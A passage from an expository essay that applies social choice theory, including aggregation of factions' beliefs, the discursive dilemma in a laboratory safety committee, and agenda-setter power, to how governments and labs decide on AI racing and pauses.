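Other experiments cast doubt on whether the existence of a core explains the stability. In *Experiments on the Core* (1981), McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook concluded that committee choice does not depend solely on whether a core exists. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee make many decisions in a row, which is closer to how a cabinet or a board works. Over time, the committees' choices moved away from the core. As in earlier studies, having no core made no noticeable difference to stability.

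Members who expect to meet again may care about fairness or take turns getting their way, which a model of a single vote leaves out. If officials behave similarly, a government's choices on chips and safety could stay steady without a majority equilibrium, or drift even when one exists. But volunteers playing for small sums have no party, career or constituency to consider, and an official with strong reasons to exploit a cycle might be less willing to settle near the middle.

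## Disagreement about risk and inconsistent group judgments

The factions that voted on export restrictions and safety requirements disagreed about what they wanted, but they knew what each policy would do. Governments in an AI race have to act without knowing whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain decisive power over the others. Race models handle this uncertainty by giving each state one set of probabilities and one set of values. But a state's factions may disagree about both, and then there may be no single set of probabilities and values that respects even the preferences all the factions share.

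In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage considered how a person ranks plans, each of which assigns an outcome to every way the world might turn out. He showed that if the ranking satisfies seven axioms, it fits the expected-utility pattern and reveals exactly one set of probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, one utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities as given, but Savage derives them from the person's choices, as one might infer a gambler's opinion of a horse from the bets he accepts. Two people can therefore both satisfy Savage's axioms and hold different probabilities. Harsanyi's argument for adding up members' utilities uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, so it assumes that everyone accepts the same odds.

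### Two factions that both want to race

Suppose hawks and market advocates must decide whether their nation should race, and both value not racing at 0. The hawks think it 90% likely that the first builder will gain decisive power. They value racing at +1 if that happens and at −5 if it doesn't, because the nation will have spent heavily and provoked its rival for nothing. The market advocates think decisive power only 10% likely. They value racing at −5 if it leads to such power, because they would hate to see their own government hold it, and at +1 otherwise, because racing gives them a profitable industry.

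| | Chance of decisive power | Value of racing if power is decisive | Value of racing if it is not | Expected value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 90% | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Market advocates | 10% | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The hawks' expected value from racing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the market advocates' is also 0.4. Both factions want to race, so by the Pareto condition the nation should too. But a single actor who held the average of the two factions' probabilities and values would expect −2 from racing and would refuse.

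Choosing a better probability than 50% doesn't help, because the averaged value of racing is −2 whether or not power is decisive. Giving the hawks more influence helps only when they have almost all of it:

| Nation's probability of decisive power | Hawks' share of the weight on values | Expected value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −2.00 |
| 90% | 50% | −2.00 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.92 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.08 |
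| 90% | 100% | +0.40 |

A nation would refuse to race even if it adopted the hawks' probability estimate and gave their values 90% of the weight. If its own estimate lies between those of the two factions, it will race only if a single faction has more than about 92% of the weight on values and also almost entirely determines that estimate.

### What the theorems rule out

The example is a case of a general result. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it for a group of two members, with four premises:

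- Each member's preferences over plans satisfy Savage's axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The group is indifferent between two plans if both members are, and it prefers one plan to another if at least one member does and neither prefers the other plan.
- The members rank at least one pair of plans the same way.

A group whose members have different utility functions can meet all four premises only if those members have identical probabilities.

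The unanimity premise forces the group to score each plan by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Suppose the two factions have equal weight. Any outcome that happens when power is decisive then counts at 0.9 times the hawks' value plus 0.1 times the market advocates' value. When power is not decisive, the multipliers swap. The nation therefore gives the hawks' values nine times as much weight as the market advocates' values in one state of the world and one-ninth as much in the other, whereas an expected-utility maximiser needs the same values in both. Giving the factions different weights would change both mixtures of values, but could make them equal only if one faction had no weight.

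The inconsistency arises only when the factions disagree about both the odds and values. If they agreed on the odds, the mixture would be the same in both states, and Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities would work. If they agreed on values, the mixture wouldn't matter, and the nation's probability would be a weighted average of theirs.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that a group derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief that all its members hold, and that it never chooses a plan when everyone would prefer another. Only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet these requirements.

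Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, does not assume that the group combines beliefs and values separately. If the group must respect only unanimous strict preferences, it has to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's values. If it must also side with any member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, as in the third premise above, no solution exists. Both results depend on a technical condition, which fails if, for example, one member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others'. Groups of three or more can then sometimes find a compromise.

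None of this produces a majority cycle. A nation that adds up its factions' expected utilities ranks every plan completely and transitively. In the example, it races while it does not know whether power would be decisive, but it would stop if it learned the answer. Either way, the factions' values would be +1 and −5, which average −2. A race model whose states learn as they go cannot represent such a nation with one set of probabilities and values.

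Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility holds even if the group has to meet only one very mild requirement of rationality, that it prefer a plan whose outcome is better in every state of the world. The nation that adds up expected utilities violates this requirement. A group could instead let its values change with the state of the world, but then its choices would no longer reveal a definite set of probabilities.

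### Unanimity for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that the remaining premise, unanimity, is too broad. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that a way of life they think backward will disappear. Everyone else treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Both groups want the bridge, and an international organisation has offered to pay for it. Mongin holds that the organisation should give no weight to their agreement, which he considers spurious because the two groups have opposite reasons for the same preference.

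Mongin argues that anyone who judges on a group's behalf needs reasons, and that a preference alone is not a reason. The reasons must come from the members, and here the members' reasons contradict each other. He thinks this leaves the judge with no verdict either way on the bridge. His view therefore removes the factions' agreement as an argument for racing, but it doesn't support the averaged actor, which expects −2 and refuses to race.

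Mongin says a democracy should still carry out what its citizens unanimously decide, whatever their motives. On his view, a nation whose factions all vote to race may legitimately do so, but their vote doesn't establish that racing is in the nation's interest. Calling the agreement spurious also doesn't help predict what the nation will do, because it will race if all its factions want to and nobody else has a say.

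The 90% and 10% in the example are invented, but the problem exists even when factions are closer together. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, any difference in probabilities creates cases of spurious unanimity. Suppose the hawks put the chance of decisive power at 12% and the market advocates at 10%, and both accept that a lottery ticket has a 44% chance of winning. The hawks then think it 50.7% likely that power will be decisive or the ticket will win, while the market advocates put this at 49.6%. Suppose one plan gives the hawks their favourite outcome if either thing happens and the market advocates theirs if neither does, and a second plan does the reverse. Both factions will prefer the first plan.

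No government would consider a plan like that. The theorems cover every conceivable plan, but a cabinet compares three or four, so small disagreements about the odds will seldom matter. Large disagreements can matter even in a choice between two policies, as the example shows.

Mongin also applies his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone agrees that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect enough to accept the second, and the other group has the opposite preference. He regards their agreement to build the bridge as spurious too. That seems to go too far, since almost any political compromise would then be spurious. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish between tastes and beliefs. People generally approve of trade based on different tastes, because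 tastes can't be wrong, but when a trade is based on incompatible beliefs, at least one party may be mistaken.

### Counting agreement only when beliefs match

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep the unanimity premise but narrow it. They illustrate this with a duel that has the same payoffs as the racing example. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Both prefer to fight only because each believes he is at least 85% likely to win. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't claim that society should stop it.

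They call a plan a lottery if all members agree on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their restricted condition applies only to lotteries, and requires the group to be indifferent between two of them whenever all its members are. They prove that a group meets this condition if and only if its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Racing is not a lottery, because the hawks and market advocates disagree about the chance of each outcome. The condition therefore doesn't require the nation to race even though both groups want to, and the averaged actor that refuses is an acceptable representative.

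This result helps race modellers because it lets them again treat the group as a single actor with one set of probabilities and one set of values. It doesn't specify the weights, and without further conditions one member could have all the weight.

The 2013 paper uses a different filter, which counts a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for every member. No shared belief could do so in the racing example, because the hawks want to race only if the probability of decisive power is above about 83%, and the market advocates only if it is below about 17%. But if each faction's worst outcome were −0.5 instead of −5, the hawks would want to race at any probability above a third, and the market advocates at any probability below two-thirds. A shared estimate of 50% would then justify racing for both, so their agreement would count even though their actual estimates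 are 90% and 10%.

### When members know different things

Averaging beliefs can give a badly wrong result if a group's members base their beliefs on different evidence. Mongin and Pivato give an example, adapted here to an AI race. Two intelligence agencies are trying to explain a rival laboratory's silence. Both think it 49% likely that the laboratory has run out of money, 49% that it has changed direction, and 2% that it is about to succeed. One agency then finds proof that the laboratory hasn't changed direction, and the other finds proof that it hasn't run out of money.

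Each agency now puts the chance of imminent success at about 4%, so their average is also about 4%, but anyone who saw both pieces of evidence would know that the laboratory is about to succeed.

The restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues also fails here. Suppose a relaxed policy works well unless the rival is about to succeed, and an emergency policy works well only if the rival is. Both agencies agree that the relaxed policy has a 96% chance of working and the emergency policy a 4% chance. Both policies therefore count as lotteries, and a version of the condition that covers strict preferences would require the government to choose the relaxed policy, which in this case is certain to fail.

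In this case, the agencies can fix the problem by talking. In a similar example from Mongin about drawing balls from an urn, once the members announce their estimates to each other, each can work out what the other must have seen, and both correct themselves. He links this to a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If two people start from the same probabilities and their revised probabilities become common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the revised probabilities must be equal. Factions whose estimates remain at 90% and 10% after open discussion must therefore have started from different assumptions, or they don't fully know or trust each other's estimates. Sharing more intelligence would help in the second case but might not in the first.

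Averaging also handles new evidence inconsistently, because the result depends on whether the nation averages before or after updating on the evidence. Suppose a test result is nine times as likely if power will be decisive as if it won't. The hawks' estimate rises from 90% to 98.8% and the market advocates' from 10% to 50%, for an average of 74.4%. But if the nation averages first, its estimate rises from 50% to 90%.

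Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows how to avoid this. Under mild requirements of continuity and respect for unanimity, only one family of rules lets a group both maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs correctly. These rules take a weighted sum of the members' values. They combine beliefs geometrically, raising each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplying them together, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. With equal weights, the factions' estimates combine to 50% before the test and 90% after it, the same result the nation gets by revising its own estimate. A group that follows such a rule is a rational agent, though it too has to disregard some unanimous preferences, such as the factions' shared wish to race.

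### Yes-or-no judgments

Organisations often have to turn uncertain beliefs into findings. An official may be 70% sure that a system is dangerous, but a rule such as "pause if the system is dangerous" requires a yes or a no. Majority votes on such findings can be inconsistent even if each member's own votes are consistent.

Suppose a laboratory's safety committee must order a pause if a system has crossed a danger threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, and must not order one otherwise. The committee's three members judge as follows.

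| | Threshold crossed? | Safeguards inadequate? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member applies the rule correctly, yet the committee finds, each time by two votes to one, that the threshold has been crossed, that the safeguards are inadequate, and that it need not pause. Only Member 1 is in the majority on both premises.

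Legal scholars noticed the pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges may accept each of these points while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) saw that the problem can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and they named this wider problem the discursive dilemma.

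They proved that other voting rules can't escape it. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions, the statement that both are true, and the denial of that statement. It has three conditions on the rule for combining judgments, which resemble Arrow's conditions for combining rankings:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of rational individual judgments.
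- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which members hold a judgment, only how many do.
- Systematicity: if members' votes on two propositions follow the same pattern, the group must treat the propositions alike.

No rule that meets these conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Completeness requires the group to accept each proposition or its denial, and consistency forbids it to accept both. Deductive closure requires it to accept whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.

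The safety committee shows why. Two members accept that the threshold has been crossed, two accept that the safeguards are inadequate, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Because each of the three claims has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the committee to accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the first two are both true, even though it has accepted neither. The argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so requiring unanimity or letting a minority decide would fail in the same way.

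### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

The committee can avoid the inconsistency by voting on only some of the questions. It will pause if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. List and Pettit call these the premise-driven and conclusion-driven approaches.

Voting on the premises gives the committee reasons that it can publish and apply to later cases. If it votes only on the conclusion, it has no agreed reason for carrying on, and a regulator that polled its members on each premise would find a majority for each of the two conditions that together require a pause.

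But the premise-driven approach can produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each point, so the premise-driven approach requires the sacrifice. Their unanimity is spurious in Mongin's sense, since each opposes the sacrifice for a different reason. Whether it should still prevail is much the same dispute as the one about the bridge.

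How often each approach gets the answer right also matters for a safety decision. Suppose each of the three committee members judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a pause really is necessary, the committee orders it 80% of the time when it decides by premises and 70% of the time when it decides by conclusion. If the threshold has been crossed but the safeguards are adequate, it pauses needlessly 9% of the time by premises and 7% by conclusion. Deciding by premises is better if a missed danger is much worse than a needless pause. The calculation assumes that members' errors are independent, which is false if they all rely on the same test results.

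It also assumes honest votes. Under the premise-driven approach, Member 2 can prevent the pause by falsely denying that the system has crossed the threshold, because that premise then loses its majority. Member 2 has no reason to lie if the group votes only on the conclusion.

List and Pettit point out that members may not even agree on which propositions are premises. Someone confident that the threshold has been crossed and that the laboratory need not pause could validly infer that the safeguards are adequate, so logic alone doesn't determine which propositions a group should use as premises.

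### How a group can still be an agent

A group that pursues a purpose needs consistent judgments to act on. List and Pettit argue that it can have them if it stops deciding each question solely by the members' votes on that question. They describe several ways to do this, each of which gives up one of the theorem's requirements.

| What the group gives up | How it decides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
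| Universal domain | Members' views converge, perhaps through discussion, until majority judgments are consistent | The method fails if they don't converge |
| Anonymity | One person or a small body decides, perhaps subject to appeal | Other members lose influence |
| Systematicity | Some propositions take priority and settle the rest | The group may overrule a majority on the rest |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what a large supermajority supports | Some questions stay open |

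The convergence method works if members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments are then those of the median member, much as a single-crossing group shares the ranking of its median faction. Members who differ only in how easily evidence alarms them would fit this pattern. The safety committee doesn't, because Members 2 and 3 are alarmed by different things.

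According to List and Pettit, the supermajority method guarantees consistency on k questions if a judgment needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. The safety committee has three questions, so a judgment needs more than two-thirds, and two members out of three are not enough. The committee would then have no view on any of the questions. If the laboratory carries on unless the committee orders a pause, having no view has the same effect as voting against a pause.

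Groups face the same problem over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September its members vote on whether to cut other spending, and a majority may vote against it. The party can override the September majority or go back on one of its promises, but it can't honour all three votes if the budget has to balance. A laboratory that adopted its policies on speed, safety and spending by separate votes would be in the same position.

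So a group can be a coherent agent only if it is prepared to hold some views that most of its members reject. Surveying its members may therefore mislead an analyst who wants to know what the group will do. Two of the three members of the safety committee oppose a pause, but whether the laboratory pauses depends on which questions it asks them.

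## Whether agenda control makes a group coherent

Whether the safety committee orders a pause depends on which questions its members vote on, so whoever chooses the questions can choose the result. Political scientists use the term "agenda setter" for whoever decides which options a group votes on and in what order. In a government, this may be a president, a committee chair or the ministry that drafts the proposals. In a laboratory, it may be the chief executive who prepares the board's papers.

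Agenda control looks like a remedy for majority cycles, because a group that votes its way through a short list always reaches a decision. Whether it makes the group coherent depends on what "coherent" means:

- Stability: policy stays where it is until circumstances or people's preferences change.
- Predictability: an outsider who knows the members' preferences and the procedure can tell in advance what the group will choose.
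- A group ranking: the group's choices follow one complete and transitive ranking, which belongs to the group and not just to one of its members.

A group's policy can be stable and predictable even when its majority preferences cycle, as when one faction holds a veto. A rival government planning its next move mostly needs that predictability. A race model needs the group to rank outcomes, because the model assigns payoffs to them. Anyone who appeals to the national interest needs that ranking to be the nation's own.

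### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose a president who shares the hawks' ranking sets the agenda for the three factions but does not vote. The factions first choose between two of the policies, then between the winner and the third. As before, majorities prefer the project to the race, the race to the moratorium, and the moratorium to the project.

If the factions vote sincerely, each backs whichever policy it prefers of the two on the ballot. The president should then put the project last:

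```
Race v. moratorium
├── race survives ────────── race v. project ──────── project wins
└── moratorium survives ──── moratorium v. project ── moratorium wins
```

The race wins the first vote with the support of the hawks and market advocates. The project then beats the race with the support of the hawks and safety advocates, and the president gets the best possible result.

The market advocates made a mistake by voting for the race in the first round, because it was bound to lose the second to the project, which they like least. If they look ahead, they will instead join the safety advocates in voting for the moratorium, which will go on to beat the project. The same agenda then produces the outcome the president likes least.

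A hawkish president who expects the factions to look ahead should put the race last:

```
Project v. moratorium
├── project survives ─────── project v. race ──────── project wins
└── moratorium survives ──── moratorium v. race ───── race wins
```

Now a first-round vote for the moratorium is in effect a vote for the race. The safety advocates like the race least, so they join the hawks in voting for the project, which then beats the race. In general, when three options form a cycle, a setter can get their favourite by putting it last if voters are sincere, or by putting last the option it beats if voters look ahead.

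| Policy in the final vote only | Result if factions vote sincerely | Result if factions look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Project | Moratorium |
| Race | Race | Project |
| Moratorium | Moratorium | Race |

The two columns differ in every row. A foreign government that knew every faction's ranking and the order of the votes would still predict the wrong policy if it misjudged how far ahead the factions think.

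In Slantchev's invented version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy sets the agenda for three advisers who vote sincerely. Majorities of the advisers prefer the blockade to military action, military action to diplomacy, and diplomacy to the blockade. If Kennedy wants the blockade, he has them vote first on military action against diplomacy, then on the winner against the blockade. If he wants military action, they start with diplomacy against the blockade, and if he wants diplomacy, with the blockade against military action. He never has to reveal his own view, and in each case the committee is on record as recommending the policy by majority vote. But if the advisers looked ahead, saving the blockade for last would get him diplomacy instead.

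Voting procedure can limit the agenda setter. As Feld and colleagues explain, parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on the status quo last. The setter can then obtain only a policy that beats the status quo, so if a moratorium is in force, the hawkish president can get the race but not the project. Feld and colleagues also report a 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast. If the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the setter can never obtain a policy that the status quo covers, in the sense used to define the uncovered set.

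These limits may be looser in practice. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that the research behind them considers only one type of agenda, while Congress and many committees also use others. When the theory includes every type in common parliamentary use, the agenda has more influence on the result, even when voters vote strategically.

Agenda setters may also exert much of their influence before any vote. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a real group that had to choose a fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary discussions had already cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Likewise, when a cabinet chooses among three AI policies, whoever wrote the shortlist has already removed most of the options.

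### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter may need only one proposal to influence the outcome. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a local referendum on public spending. An official who wants to spend as much as possible, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law. The model assumes a single vote with full turnout, voters who decide independently and have single-peaked preferences, and an official who knows those preferences but cannot change that level.

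The same logic applies to a state AI programme whose size is measured from 0 to 10. Suppose the median member of the legislature wants 5, the proposing minister wants 9, and everyone prefers sizes closer to their own ideal. If the programme is now at 2, it is 3 units from the median member's ideal. If the median member votes yes when indifferent, they will accept any size from 2 to 8, because 8 is also 3 units away. The minister therefore proposes 8, and it passes.

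| Status quo | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | The median member would accept up to 10, so the minister's ideal passes |
| 2 | 8 | The median member would accept no more than 8 |
| 3 | 7 | The median member would accept no more than 7 |
| 5 | 5 | The median member would reject any change |
| 7 | 7 | The median member would reject an increase, and the minister will not propose a cut |

The worse the status quo is for the voters, the more the minister can extract from them. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can spend a certain amount without asking them. They applied this reasoning to a proposal then before Congress that aimed to cut waste by making federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. They warned that the threat of losing a popular programme entirely could help an agency win a bigger budget.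 A law that ended a state AI programme unless the legislature renewed it could strengthen the programme's director in the same way.

They also suggested a test using Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. The limit grew by 6% a year from a base that reflected the district's spending in 1916. If officials have this kind of power, districts with a low 1916 base should later spend more than otherwise similar districts. If competition produces the median voter's preferred budget, the old base should make no difference.

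In the example, policy is stable because once the programme has reached 8, only the minister could propose a cut. Policy can also be predicted from three numbers, provided everyone judges policies by distance. Romer and Rosenthal give an example of three voters deciding whether to replace a bridge. The voter whose approval limits the budget changes several times as the quality of the old bridge improves.

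However, the nation's choices do not reveal a group ranking. A person with a single ranking of the sizes would choose the same one wherever they started, unless change itself had drawbacks. This nation chooses 8 if it starts at 2 but stays at 5 if it starts there. An analyst who saw the programme grow from 2 to 8 might conclude that the nation's ideal was 8 and wrongly expect a programme of size 5 to grow too.

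The nation changes policy only when both the minister and a majority gain. As with the government of two ministers who each have a veto, some pairs of policies have no ranking. Any two sizes between 5 and 9 are unranked, because the minister prefers the larger and the median member prefers the smaller.

### One issue at a time

Majorities choosing on several issues at once can replace almost any policy, yet legislatures do not constantly revise their policies. In 1979 Shepsle suggested that legislative rules explain this stability, and he developed the idea with Weingast in 1981. Legislatures divide issues among committees and often forbid amendments on unrelated subjects. A structure-induced equilibrium is a policy that no proposal allowed by such rules can defeat, even if a majority would prefer another policy that the rules do not allow a vote on.

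In the earlier example, the package of medians on exports and safety, (5, 0), beat every proposal that changed one issue but lost to (1, 2), which changes both. If one committee handles exports, another handles safety, and no proposal may change both, then neither committee can propose (1, 2), and no permitted proposal beats (5, 0).

Besides a division of labour, this requires that amendments stay within the committee's subject and that each faction's preferred level of safety not depend on the level of export restrictions. If that preference did depend on export restrictions, the result could change with the order in which the committees reported.

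The equilibrium also depends on how the legislature divides the issues. Suppose one committee decides how strict AI policy should be overall, measured by the sum of the two numbers, and the other decides how much stricter safety rules should be than export rules, measured by the difference.

| | Ideal package | Sum | Safety minus exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market advocates | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hawks | (10, 0) | 10 | −10 |
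| Safety advocates | (5, 9) | 14 | 4 |
| Median | | 10 | 0 |

A sum of 10 and a difference of 0 give the package (5, 5). The nation now has much stricter safety requirements, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Committees can also keep a policy in place by doing nothing. If hawks control the exports committee and restrictions are at 7, they will not send a bill to the full legislature, because the legislature would amend the level to 5. The restrictions stay at 7, and any other level from 5 to 15 would also stay in place.

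Divided jurisdictions therefore make policy stable and predictable to an outsider who knows the rules. They do not give the nation a ranking, since it keeps (5, 0) even though a majority prefers (1, 2). They do not substitute one faction's ranking either. No faction wants (5, 0) most, because the level of exports comes from the safety advocates and the level of safety from the other two.

### Having the last word

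Agenda control can pass from one person to another during the process. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) studies groups whose members take turns making proposals. Each proposal that passes becomes the policy that the next one has to beat, and the group implements whichever policy remains after the final round.

For example, five ministries might each want a research centre that would benefit its own ministry by 4 and cost each of the five about 1. If no centre is planned when the last ministry makes its proposal, it will propose its own centre and two others. Those three ministries each gain 4 − 3 = 1 and the other two each lose 3, so the package passes by three votes to two.

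If one of those two has an earlier turn, it can limit its loss by proposing that the government build only the last ministry's centre. The two then lose 1 each instead of 3, and the last ministry gains 3 instead of 1, so all three vote for the proposal. The last ministry has no reason to change anything in the final round, because it already has exactly what it wants.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that this happens in such spending decisions whenever more than a bare majority of members can make proposals, or the last proposer also has an earlier turn. They assume that the group has an odd number of members, at least five, and that members look ahead and know the order of proposals and the number of rounds. They also assume that no project is too expensive compared with the others, and that any bare majority can gain by building its own members' projects. In a large group, the last proposer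 almost certainly prevails even if members know little about the order in advance.

If some policy is a Condorcet winner, however, the group chooses it as long as a majority of members can make proposals, because once somebody has proposed it, no other policy can replace it as the final result. In the spending decisions, which have no Condorcet winner, sharing out the right to propose helps whoever speaks last, and a different order of speakers would give a different policy.

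### A setter who adapts

Under McKelvey's theorem, a setter can lead sincere voters almost anywhere, but work on agendas fixed in advance suggested that voters could protect themselves by looking ahead. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) found that this protection largely disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

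Suppose a moratorium is in force, the hawkish president can make two proposals, and the factions look ahead. The president first proposes the race:

```
Moratorium (in force) v. race
├── race passes ──── president then proposes project ──── project beats race
└── race fails ───── president then proposes race again ── race beats moratorium
```

If the race passes, the nation will end up with the project. If it fails, the nation will end up with the race, because the president will propose it again and the factions will have no later vote to consider. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between the project and the race. The safety advocates like the race least, so they vote for it to get the project instead. The market advocates vote against the race, their favourite, because its defeat now would lead to its adoption later. The race passes, and the project then replaces it.

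The first vote here is the same as in the agenda that saved the project for last, where the factions looked ahead and kept the moratorium. Under that agenda, the president had to put the project to the final vote even against the moratorium, which would beat it. A president who can adapt would instead propose the race against the moratorium, so voting for the moratorium no longer protects anyone from the race.

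Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. They prove that the setter of a manipulable choice gets their favourite from any starting point, as long as the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies. The three factions' choice is manipulable for a setter who shares any one faction's ranking. Given enough rounds, a hawkish setter therefore always gets the project, one who sides with the market advocates gets the race, and one who sides with the safety advocates gets the moratorium.

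An agenda setter's favourite policy can win even if every voter prefers the policy in force. Suppose the setter ranks four policies w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and z is in force. One voter ranks them z, w, x, y, another x, y, z, w, and the third y, z, w, x. All three prefer z to w, but the setter gets w by proposing y, then x, then w. Each proposal passes because a majority prefers the eventual outcome of passing it to the eventual outcome of rejecting it.

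The theorem assumes that the setter alone makes proposals, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and each voter votes as if their vote could decide the result. It also assumes that the number of rounds is finite and known by the time it matters. It does not assume that the setter can make binding promises.

If a Condorcet winner exists, the choice is manipulable only when that policy is also the setter's favourite. The 2022 version of *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* explains that on a single issue, a setter cannot improve on any policy between the median voter's ideal and the setter's own. With two issues, the setter cannot always get their favourite policy if it lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. With three or more issues, the setter nearly always gets their favourite or something very close to it.

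A setter therefore gains by bundling issues. A president who faces resistance to a policy on chips and safety could add a third subject to the bill, even one on which current policy is already what the president wants. Adding money also works. If benefits can move freely between members, the setter can get their favourite outcome under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. When a proposal needs a fixed number of votes, the setter needs at most as many rounds as the rule's Nakamura number, which is five for a board of nine that requires seven votes.

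Deadlines matter because the setter's power comes from voters' fear of what will happen in the final round. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with studies in which groups can reconsider a policy indefinitely and the setter has much less power. They conclude that a setter benefits from inventing a deadline if there is no natural one. In an AI race, a claim that the nation must decide before its rival's next system appears would serve as such a deadline whether or not it was true.

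Real setters are unlikely to have this much power, since they don't know everyone's preferences and other people can usually make proposals too. Ali and colleagues cite more modest evidence of agenda power, namely that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence over policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with authority over procedure.

### Riker's objection

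In 1980 William Riker argued that institutions can't be the final explanation of stability, because people choose institutions too. Members who expect to lose under one set of rules have a reason to replace it. If the group's preferences over policies are circular, its preferences over the rules that lead to those policies may also be circular.

The three factions show how a cycle over policies can become a cycle over rules. If they look ahead and the agenda is fixed in advance, putting the race last leads to the project, putting the moratorium last leads to the race, and putting the project last leads to the moratorium. If the factions vote on which agenda to use, a majority prefers the first agenda to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so that vote would need an agenda of its own.

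Romer and Rosenthal had seen a similar problem with their own setter. Voters who want less spending would gain a great deal by weakening the setter's monopoly on proposals, but they might find it hard to organise. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would lead to the median voter's preferred policy or leave the setter with some of the power.

One reply to Riker is that rules are harder to change than policies. Changing a constitution or a company's charter takes time and often a large majority. If the three factions are equal in size and new rules need more than two-thirds of the votes, no change in the cycle can pass, because each has the support of only two factions. Even without such a requirement, each change of agenda improves the result for its two supporters by only one place in their rankings, while the third faction falls from its first choice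 to its last. Supporters may not think that gain justifies the effort of changing the rules.

Factions may tolerate a rule they dislike if it governs next year's budget, but not if it decides who will control superintelligence. The argument that rules last because changing them takes too much effort is therefore weaker for an AI race than for ordinary legislation. A high threshold for changing the rules is more reliable, as long as the losing side continues to obey them.

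Another reply is that people tend to keep the rules they know, partly because they can't foresee who would benefit from new ones. This status quo bias slows change without preventing it, which may be enough for a modeller. If a race lasts five years and the rules last twenty, it is reasonable to treat the rules as fixed. But neither reply explains why a nation has one set of rules instead of another, and the policy that emerges still depends on past decisions about procedure.

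### Whose preferences the choices show

| Mechanism | When policy is stable | What an outsider must know to predict it | Whose ranking the choices follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of votes fixed in advance | Until someone reopens the question | The order, the rankings and how far ahead members look | No fixed person's, since the result changes with the order |
| Take-it-or-leave-it proposal | While only the setter can make proposals | The status quo and the ideal points of the setter and the median member | Nobody's, because both the setter and the median member must gain |
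| One issue at a time | While the committees keep their jurisdictions | The ideal points and the division of issues | Nobody's, because a different member may be the median on each issue |
| Last word | Until a new round of proposals begins | Who speaks last | The last proposer's, in spending decisions |
| Setter who adapts | While the same setter stays in office | The setter's favourite, if the choice is manipulable | The setter's |

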